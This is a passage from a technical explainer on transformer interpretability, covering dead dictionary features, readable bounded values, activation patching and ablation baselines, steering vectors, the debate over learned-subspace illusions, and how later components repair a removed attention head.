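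Features probably die because training starts from random directions. A direction that lies mostly outside the space the activations occupy has a small dot product with every activation, so it never makes the top $k$, gets no training signal from the reconstruction, and stays where it is. Rank can't be the whole explanation, though, because the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank but very different shares of dead features at the sparser setting. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open.

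To prevent dead features, the researchers start the features inside the space that the activations occupy. They find the strongest directions in a sample of activations (768 of 4,096 in most experiments) and project the initial feature directions onto them. With 50 active features, this cut the number of dead features in layer 15 from about 16,100 to 4 and the reconstruction error by 5%. An older method, which adds a loss term to revive dead features, left 55 dead and cut the error by 3%. In a dictionary of about a million features, the new initialisation left many dead until the researchers also stopped the optimiser from updating inactive features. Together, the two changes reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%.

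Accuracy therefore increases much less than the number of live features does. A dictionary with few dead features wastes less computation, but the revived features may help little in explaining the layer.

### Values that are readable by design

Dictionaries reconstruct meaning after training. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) instead changed the model so that each entry of a value vector has a fixed meaning from the start:

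$$v_j = \sigma(x_j W_V), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

The sigmoid keeps every entry of the value vector between 0 and 1, and each entry expresses how far some property holds at position $j$. The output projection stays unconstrained. Because the sigmoid acts on each entry separately, the model can no longer rotate or rescale its values and undo the change afterwards.

Two penalties during training make the entries easier to interpret. One pushes them towards 0, so that each is active in few contexts, and the other pushes them towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. With ordinary values, training could lower the first penalty without making the values sparser, by shrinking them and enlarging $W_O$. A second design combines pairs of such entries into "A and B" or "A and not B". Oskin had also tried forcing each head's output to correspond to vocabulary tokens, but the values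 then became constants that did not depend on the text.

Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Between 38% and 62% of the bounded entries were selective, meaning that they varied with the text and were close to 0 or 1 on more than half of all tokens. The share rose to between 70% and 95% in the deepest layers. Only about half of the selective entries that Oskin sampled had a clear meaning, such as words for people or business terms.

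Oskin describes the quality of these models as on a par with an ordinary one. The fully bounded version of the simple design did worse, with a perplexity of 146 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 109 for the ordinary model. The more ambitious models combined "A and B" values with feed-forward layers in which some units are also logical operations. The gap in perplexity for these models grew with training:

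| Model | Perplexity after one pass over the data | Perplexity after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 109.4 | 78.1 |
| Readable, 25% of feed-forward units named | 115.7 | 98.2 |
| Readable, 50% of feed-forward units named | 109.9 | 94.6 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the readable models went from at most 6% worse to more than 20% worse. Each result comes from a single training run, and accuracy differed less than perplexity, so the size of the performance loss is uncertain. But the second pass doesn't fit well with the claim that readability doesn't hurt performance. Training can also fail. In a model with nine bounded and three ordinary heads per layer, the ordinary heads in some layers came to write vectors more than 100 times as long as those from the bounded heads, and the model diverged.

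### What a named feature explains

The readable model also shows that naming a component's role can explain little about a prediction. When the model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", the largest contribution from a feed-forward unit was 2.14 logits, while no attention head contributed more than 0.77. One deep head had a readable role, responding to words of praise and criticism, but it did not itself promote "worst".

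A feature's name describes the content in a head's output. Direct feature attribution shows which value vectors that content came from, but it takes the attention weights as given. Friedman and colleagues' rules partly explain those weights, one head at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) starts from features instead, using the model's weights to find those that would attract attention from later heads or direct it to a few targets.

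Names are also less reliable in late layers. When He and colleagues had a language model score how well explanations fit dictionary features and the simple heads of their replacement layer, the scores fell with depth for both. They could not tell whether late features mix more meanings or whether the scoring method misses long-range patterns. Even a reliable name can add little in late layers because, like a lens reading there, it may only restate the model's prediction.

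Features have been most useful where they suggested a hypothesis that researchers could test without the dictionary. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that GPT-2 small picks between "Mary" and "John" largely by using information about position, but did not establish what that information was. Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time in layer 5 and found three that mattered, all of which responded to a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after "and".

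They then replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name. Outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the effect on the logit difference. Outputs from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved just 43%. The features suggested looking at "and", but the evidence that the model uses it came from changing the activations.

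## Testing a value site by changing it

Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention layers, so their experiment could not show which value vectors carried the order of the names. Changing a single value vector, or a single direction inside one, is a more precise test, but its result is easier to misread.

### What responds at each site

In the tiny two-head model, the first position holds $(2, 1)$, and head 1 attends to that position with a weight of 0.75. Suppose an experimenter raises the first coordinate from 2 to 4. Head 1 uses that coordinate for both its key and its value, so the result depends on whether the change is applied to the key or the value.

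| What changes | Attention weight on position 1 | Value at position 1 | Head activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Key only | 0.90 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Value only | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Residual stream | 0.90 | 4 | 3.6 |

Changing the key alone adds 0.3 and changing the value alone adds 1.5, but changing both adds 2.1, because the head multiplies attention weights by values. The effect of a residual-stream patch therefore can't be divided exactly into a part due to attention and a part due to content. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which such interaction effects grew with the distance between the original and patched activations.

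In a real model, a change to the residual stream also reaches the feed-forward layer and everything above it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) gives this as a reason to steer queries instead, since the effect on the attention scores is then a single term that can be written exactly. A change to the residual stream may still act mainly through a few routes, however. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how steering vectors make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen-3 8B refuse requests, and found that the strongest connections led mostly to attention values, feed-forward layers and the unembedding.

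Changing only the values while keeping the original attention weights tests what a head copies from a position. Changing the head activation $z_i$ can't isolate a source position's contribution, because an activation of 3.0 has the same effect on later layers whether it came from a larger value, a larger weight or a different token. Changing the attention layer's output also combines the heads, so heads with opposing effects can make the layer appear to do little. In the tiny model, head 1 adds 1.5 to Q's lead and head 2 adds 3 to P's, so the layer's net effect favours P by only 1.5.

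At some sites, a patch is guaranteed to succeed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* for two cases: copying the residual stream at every position of one layer, and copying it at the last position after the last layer. Each patch changes the prediction exactly as much as swapping the whole input would, because everything that determines the prediction passes through the patched numbers. The success of such a patch is therefore not evidence of where the model computed its answer. A patch at a few positions has no such guarantee and can overshoot. In Pythia-410m, copying the adjective and the verb of a film review at layer 14 moved the prediction 20% further than swapping the entire review did.

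### Zero, average or another prompt's value

An ablation also needs a replacement value. Suppose a head adds 11 to the lead of "Mary" over "John" on prompts where Mary is the right answer and 9 where John is. Its average contribution is 10, and a small part depends on the answer. On a Mary prompt, zeroing the head's value lowers the lead by 11. Replacing it with the average lowers the lead by 1, using the value from a John prompt lowers it by 2, and using the value from another Mary prompt doesn't lower it at all. All four results are correct, but each measures the head's effect relative to a different baseline.

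Zero ablation is a poor way to show what a head contributes to a choice, because it also removes the part of the head's output that stays the same across inputs. Later layers may depend on that constant part as a fixed offset. Zeroing is useful for studying the constant part itself, as with the value of an attention sink.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a value and removes the part that varies, so it cannot show whether the model needs the constant part. It also handles binary information badly. If a head writes +1 when the repeated name came first and −1 when it came second, and both orders are equally common, the average is 0, which matches neither kind of sentence. Averaging a value vector at one position also requires that position to play the same role in every prompt, which is true of fixed templates but not of ordinary text.

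Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, so it tests only what differs between the two prompts. This makes it precise when the prompts are well chosen. Wang and colleagues used it to separate the position of a name from its identity. However, it removes the right information and supplies wrong information at the same time, so a head that only passes on a misleading signal can look as important as one that the model depends on. If the second prompt is chosen at random, it is also hard to tell which difference mattered.

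Later components can compensate for any of these replacements, so a small effect is weaker evidence than a large one. Liu and Chen mention another option, "optimal" ablation, which uses the replacement that distorts the model least.

### Adding the same vector to every value

Steering adds a vector instead of replacing one. Suppose an experimenter adds the same vector $s$ to the input of one head's value projection at every position and leaves the queries and keys alone. The new head activation is

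$$z_i' = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j + s)\,W_V = z_i + \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\Big)\, s\,W_V = z_i + s\,W_V ,$$

because the attention weights add up to 1. After the output projection, the head writes an extra

$$s\,W_V W_O = s\,W_{OV}$$

at every position, whatever its attention pattern. In the tiny model, adding $(1, 0)$ to head 1's value input raises the two values from 2 and 0 to 3 and 1. The activation becomes $0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 1 = 2.5$, and the head writes $(2.5, 5)$ instead of $(1.5, 3)$. The difference is $(1, 2)$, the first row of the head's OV matrix. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 the difference would be the same.

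*DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves attention unchanged. This adds the same number to all of a reading position's attention scores, and the softmax cancels it. Adding the same vector to every query does change attention, because the change in each score depends on the key.

The result for values holds only if the experimenter adds the vector at every position. Steering only the positions in a set $P$ shrinks the extra term to $s\,W_{OV} \sum_{j \in P} a_{ij}$, which depends on attention.

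Normalisation breaks the result in a similar way. Most steering adds $s$ to the residual stream $h_j$ before the layer normalises it. With RMSNorm, let $r_j$ be the root mean square of $h_j$, $r_j'$ that of $h_j + s$, and $\gamma$ the learned gain. Even with the attention weights held fixed, the head activation becomes

$$z_i' = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\frac{r_j}{r_j'}\,v_j \;+\; \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}}{r_j'}\Big)\,(s \odot \gamma)\,W_V ,$$

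where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The original values change size, and the steering term now depends on where the head attends. An attention sink, with its very large residual stream, nearly erases $s$. If $r_j'$ is 50 at the sink and 1 elsewhere, a head that gives the sink 75% of its attention receives about 0.27 of the steering term, and a head that gives it 25% receives about 0.76. So the same vector steers some heads much harder than others.

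*What Drives Representation Steering?* includes the gain $\gamma$ in its decomposition of how steering changes head outputs. It also passes the steering vector through individual heads' value projections and decodes the results into tokens. Only some heads gave the same top tokens for every refusal-steering method.

### A steering vector that mostly added one word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026, first released in September 2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used this derivation to explain how steering improves mathematical reasoning. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to train a single vector, added to the residual stream after one layer. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks, with answers sampled from the model's probabilities.

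| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector after the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector after the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector trained between the last layer's attention and feed-forward parts | 38.8 | 19.9 |
| One vector after every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The starting point is low partly because of the sampling. Qwen scored 24.8 with no training when it always took its most probable token.

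A vector added after the last layer can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. In Qwen, such a vector closed half of the gap to full training. When Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to it, the top token was "To". Across 1,000 prompts, the vector's largest increases in next-token probability were also for "To", at the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt of the original model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

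In Llama the last-layer vector helped much less, and the corresponding word was "Step". With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because a last-layer vector cannot stop acting after the first word.

They also moved the vector from the second-to-last layer to different points in the last one. In Qwen, adding it after attention kept over half of its gain. Moving it past the feed-forward part as well reduced the effect to about that of the last-layer vector. Feeding it to the query or key projection of any single head did little, but feeding it to one head's value projection recovered the rest of the gain. This fits the derivation, since the head would deliver a constant vector to the feed-forward part regardless of its attention pattern. In Llama, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no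 single head accounted for the rest.

The vector trained between the attention and feed-forward parts did as well as the one trained before attention, and Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier vector bypasses attention. This match is weaker evidence than the placement tests, because two separately trained vectors can reach the same score in different ways. The derivation also ignores normalisation, which mattered elsewhere in the same model. Vectors after layers 23 and 24 of Qwen scored only about 21, while vectors after the neighbouring layers scored 35.5 and 38.2. Training the vector just after the next layer's input normalisation largely restored performance.

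Apart from those two layers, a vector after any single layer in Qwen, from the first to the second-to-last, scored between 35 and 40. Success at one layer was therefore weak evidence of where the model reasons.

Steering a late head's values may improve a behaviour only by raising the probability of a useful opening word. Adding a constant vector $s$ to the head's value input at every position adds $s\,W_{OV}$ to the residual stream, which the unembedding turns into a nearly fixed list of logit changes. An experimenter can test for this by adding the top tokens of $s\,W_{OV} W_U$ to the unmodified model's prompt and checking whether the behaviour also improves.

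### A patch that wakes a dormant path

Another way to narrow an intervention is to patch a single direction inside an activation and leave everything perpendicular to it alone. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$u_A + \big((u_B - u_A) \cdot d\big)\, d .$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $d$ by training the direction until the patched model gives the answer that belongs to prompt B. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can produce that answer without being part of the model's normal computation.

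Their example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$. The first hidden number varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second affects the output but is always 0, so the path through it is dormant. Here is what happens when an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5:

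| Patch | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First two numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Replacing the component along the direction in the third row has the same effect as replacing the third hidden number, which carries the signal. It takes the difference between the runs in the first number, which does not affect the output, and adds half of it to the second, which is the same for every input. Replacing the first and second numbers completely has no effect.

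Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They trained one direction in the activations of layer 8's feed-forward part, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

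| Patch at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

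The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without the part of it that cannot influence anything. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect and closely matched the direction that the name-moving heads read. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because every update to a position passes through it, and they found no direction there that all later query projections ignore. They found an even more effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers.

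A single head's value input resembles the feed-forward case. The value projection discards most directions of the residual stream, so a direction trained on that input alone can easily combine a difference that the head ignores with a direction that the head reads but that never varies. Patching the whole value vector for comparison would reveal this, because the ignored part never reaches the value vector.

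### The reply and later tests

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test can reject a faithful direction. In the example network, the third hidden number carries the signal, so patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that direction gives an output of only 1.8.

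The calculation is flawed because the remaining vector is shorter than 1, and a directional patch requires a vector of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the vector gives 5. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and both directions fail the test without rescaling. The test cannot distinguish them in this network, where the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues had noted that rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions, but argued that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components.

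Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. They read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and pointed out that the logit difference can fall by half while the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues held that a component accounting for half of the difference still matters, because three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on recalled facts, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could have learned simply to return one answer. The two sides later came closer, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

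*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a model's normal activations from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways that natural inputs do not. To create cases with a known answer, Liu and Chen took four models of up to 7 billion parameters and planted units that stayed silent on every test prompt. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted units, except in a variant where every neuron stayed within its normal range. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 has a strong signal of its own, DAS mostly did not use the planted units.

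In unmodified models, Liu and Chen's detector flagged at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patches and standard DAS. When they barred DAS from the strongest natural directions in Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on agreement. The low rate for ordinary patches and standard DAS is limited reassurance for attention values, because the detector examines only feed-forward neurons at the last position and missed nearly all planted paths in which each neuron stayed within its normal range.

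Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a learned direction can have more effect than the whole activation that contains it. If the output responds to the activation with slope $w$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations, patching along $d$ changes the output by approximately

$$(\Delta \cdot d)(d \cdot w) ,$$

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. In the example network, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$. The misleading direction contributes 4, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes −4, and the third hidden number contributes 4, for a total of 4. The most effective direction contributes 8.3, which would push the output to 9.3 even though the input 5 only ever gives 5. A training objective that rewards larger changes favours such directions.

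They tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last layer's output, the median effect of DAS trained in the usual way was 1.6 to 3 times that of swapping the whole input, depending on the model. Training DAS to match the effect of the swap brought it to within a median of 3% of that effect. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%, although it passed their test.

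In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, often by changing attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole residual stream at the verb of a film review, at layer 10, moved the prediction 9% as far as swapping the review did. A direction learned by DAS at the same place moved it 86% as far, partly by making later heads attend more to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights, DAS lost 58% of its advantage over whole-activation patches across all the sites, while those patches kept 90% of their own effect.

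## How later components make up for a removed head

When an experimenter removes a head, the layers after it receive a different input and change their outputs. If those changes push the prediction back towards its original value, an effect researchers call self-repair, the experiment understates the head's contribution. Part of this effect is a by-product of how the final normalisation works, rather than a mechanism for recovering from damage.

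### The gap between two measurements

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined self-repair for a single head by comparing its direct effect with its total effect on the logit of the correct next token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect when the experimenter replaces its output, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit, including any resulting changes in later layers. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement, taken from unrelated text, adds almost nothing. The direct effect then changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

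The meaning of a negative result depends on what the head was doing. If the head had been lowering the right token's logit, a negative result is expected from repair, because later components lower the logit again. If the head had been raising it, a negative result means that later components did worse without the head, which the researchers call downstream breakage.

Some of a removed head's effect can be repaired without any other component changing, as the three-component example from the attribution section shows. Head A wrote 6 of the 8 units along the direction $g$ that separates the right token from the wrong one. The final scale was 4, so the right token led by 2, and head A's share of that lead was 1.5. Removing head A leaves 2 units. With the scale frozen at 4, the lead falls by exactly that share, to 0.5. But removing the head also shortens the final vector, which lowers the scale.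 If the scale drops to 2.5, the lead falls only to $2/2.5 = 0.8$, so 0.3 of the expected loss of 1.5 is repaired.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found much larger repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last token with its output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 different replacements. They measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token before and after the replacement.

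Removing a layer should weaken the model's prediction by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers also lose the information it provides. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In the examples that the paper shows, the direct effect of layer 20's attention rose sharply after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the direct effects of the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

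Removing the attention layer that promoted the leading token also changed the effect of the late feed-forward layers. They lowered that token's logit less than they did in ordinary runs.

McGrath and colleagues measured total compensation by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. Compensation was most closely related to the removed layer's direct effect at intermediate depths, and at layer 23 a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more when an early layer was removed, but when layer 23 was removed, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers.

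Removing a head can leave the output unchanged for two opposite reasons. In the first case, the head writes $x$ and a later component cancels whatever the head writes, so their combined output is 0 with or without the head, and the head has no net effect. In the second case, the later component writes nothing while the head is present but writes $x$ when the head is removed, so the combined output is $x$ either way, and the head normally supplies all of it. Measuring the later component's direct effect in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, because it is $-x$ in the first and 0 in the second.

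Repair can occur without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations. Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without it, and the model still showed repair. The GPT-2 study of "Mary" and "John" had suggested that dropout led the model to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so reward redundancy, but they did not test this.

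### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore replaced one head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training data. They repeated the measurement on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama, sometimes with fewer tokens. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so to compare models, they averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

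Many late-layer heads in these models showed repair, but it was almost never complete. Removing a repaired head still lowered the right token's logit by a small but noticeable amount. This amount varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M had large direct effects on individual tokens, but these showed no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was removed. An average such as "70% repaired" would therefore be a poor guide to a particular prediction.

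Repair occurred even when the removed head was in the last layer. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input, so a last-layer head is followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding.

### A shorter final vector

For such a head, the repair formula can be worked out exactly. Let $s$ be the final scale in the original run and $s'$ the scale after the ablation. Then

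$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

The first term enlarges the whole original logit, and the second enlarges the loss from removing the head. In the worked example $s/s' = 1.6$, so the change is $0.6 \times 2 - 1.6 \times 1.5 = -1.2$, which reduces the lead from 2 to 0.8. Repair occurs when the original logit is larger than the head's contribution, as it usually is.

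The final LayerNorm scale helps make up for a removed head only if it shrinks. It usually does, because components that favour the same token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens their sum. Rushing and Nanda tested this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 90.66% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 100% when they replaced it with zero. For another last-layer head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

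Small changes in scale matter because they multiply the whole logit. If two tokens are 10 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2, which is sizeable when most heads' direct effects are below 1.

The paper reports that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is an average over the tokens where the head matters most, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. The discussion later treats it as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the worked example, normalisation repairs 20% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the repair. Without the cap, the averages were too extreme to interpret, so the researchers present the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. Freezing the normalisation scale during an ablation removes this kind of repair entirely, as would running a model that Baroni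 and colleagues fine-tuned to use a fixed number instead of the scale.

### Components that had been pushing the other way

Much of the remaining repair comes from components that oppose a signal and stop when it disappears. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

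One study looked for erasing neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M after replacing a head just before it. On the tokens where that layer repaired most, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect on the right token in the intact model and a less negative one after the replacement. The layer as a whole mostly supported the right token, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden this neuron.

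A few neurons often provided a large part of the compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of a late head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied between tokens. In the Pythia-160M example, even the neuron that helped most often was among the ten most helpful for only 16% of tokens. The paper gives no overall share for this mechanism, because slight changes in the experimental set-up could quickly change the result. The researchers also suspect that about 40% of neurons make small changes that largely cancel out, so the most helpful neurons can together compensate for more than the layer as a whole does.

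Attention heads can do the same thing. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression makes heads L10H7 and L11H10 push down names that earlier heads promote. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name-moving heads and compared the direct contribution of each later component before, $x_c$, and after, $y_c$. They defined the share of repair that component $c$ explains as

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i} (y_i - x_i)} .$$

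By this measure, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. L11H10 also compensates for L10H7, which is one layer earlier. When L10H7 is removed, the copied name remains more strongly predicted, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

The worked example can include this mechanism if head B's −2 was suppressing head A's prediction and head B writes nothing once head A is removed.

| What responds when head A is removed | Units along $g$ | Final scale | Lead | Repair |
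|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The scale | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Head B | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Together the two responses repair 1.1, more than the sum of 0.8 they repair separately, because the smaller scale also enlarges the units that head B no longer cancels. Dividing the repair into shares requires assigning this extra 0.3 to one of them. Rushing and Nanda assign it to normalisation, whose share they compute as the repair not explained by changes in heads and feed-forward layers.

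### Backup heads

The other large contribution in the "Mary" and "John" task comes from heads that do little in the intact model and start copying the right name when the name movers are missing. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output steers these backup heads and the suppressing heads in opposite directions:

| Head type | When name movers promote a name | Effect of attending to the name |
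|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | attends to it more | lowers its logit |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit |

Removing the name movers weakens suppression and strengthens copying, and both raise the correct name's logit. Both changes come through the queries, so a backup head can attend much more to "Mary" while its value vector there stays exactly the same.

It is less clear what the backup heads detect. The name movers write a direction into the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues passed the change in the name movers' output on to the later heads' queries, but left out the part along this direction. Leaving it out made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to something else that the name movers write.

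The word "backup" may also be misleading. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw these heads copy names without any ablation. When the researchers copied the residual stream that the name movers read into the input of the backup heads, the backup heads also began moving names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers cancel the signal after acting on it. The idea fits a broader hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer receives a draft of the prediction and corrects its remaining errors. In GPT-2 medium, for example, one head's direct effect shrank when the researchers added its own output to its input. But later components did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token heads or heads that continue repeated sequences, so the hypothesis can't cover every head.

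Backup heads do little in the intact model, so ordinary importance scores miss them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28 on their prompts. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

Their method removes each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and scores the growth in its effect. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of heads already removed, $\delta z_u$ the change in the logits from removing head $u$ alone, and $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}$ the change from removing it after $\mathcal{S}$, the score is

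$$\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u) ,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a logit change and gives more weight to tokens that the model considers likely. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is.

The score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Its average precision was lower, at 0.557, because other heads were mixed in with the backups near the top of the ranking. To check that the result depended on which heads were missing, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. With these removed, the score identified the backups no better than chance (40%). Holding the highest-scoring heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers sharply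 reduced the correct name's lead, so these heads do compensate for the removed ones.

Some important circuits may have no backup of this kind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that each of four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the rest of the model with the same method. It found almost nothing in any of the four that could do the same job, though this search might miss a backup spread thinly over many connections.

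### Does repair exist outside ablation experiments?

Ablations can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces, so repair might be an artefact of the method. Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately. After finding the normalisation effect, they warned that other cases of repair might also be uninteresting consequences of putting the model in an unnatural state. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), supports this concern by proving that the interaction effects in patching grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

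Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether repair switches on when a signal is lost or is already present in the intact model. They gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried slightly more than half of the difference between the right and wrong answers. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers set them to chosen points on a scale. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus that on the present one, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to the dose

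$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so $m = 4$. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −4, which moves it far past the 3 that would indicate a false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +4, which exaggerates its existing signal that the statement is false. Zero ablation is therefore a different intervention on each statement. Setting the neuron to 4, its average over both statements, is a dose of 0 on either.

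The researchers then measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, supported the right verdict at each dose. They had picked these directions because their weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". Between doses of −1 and 1, the support roughly followed a straight line,

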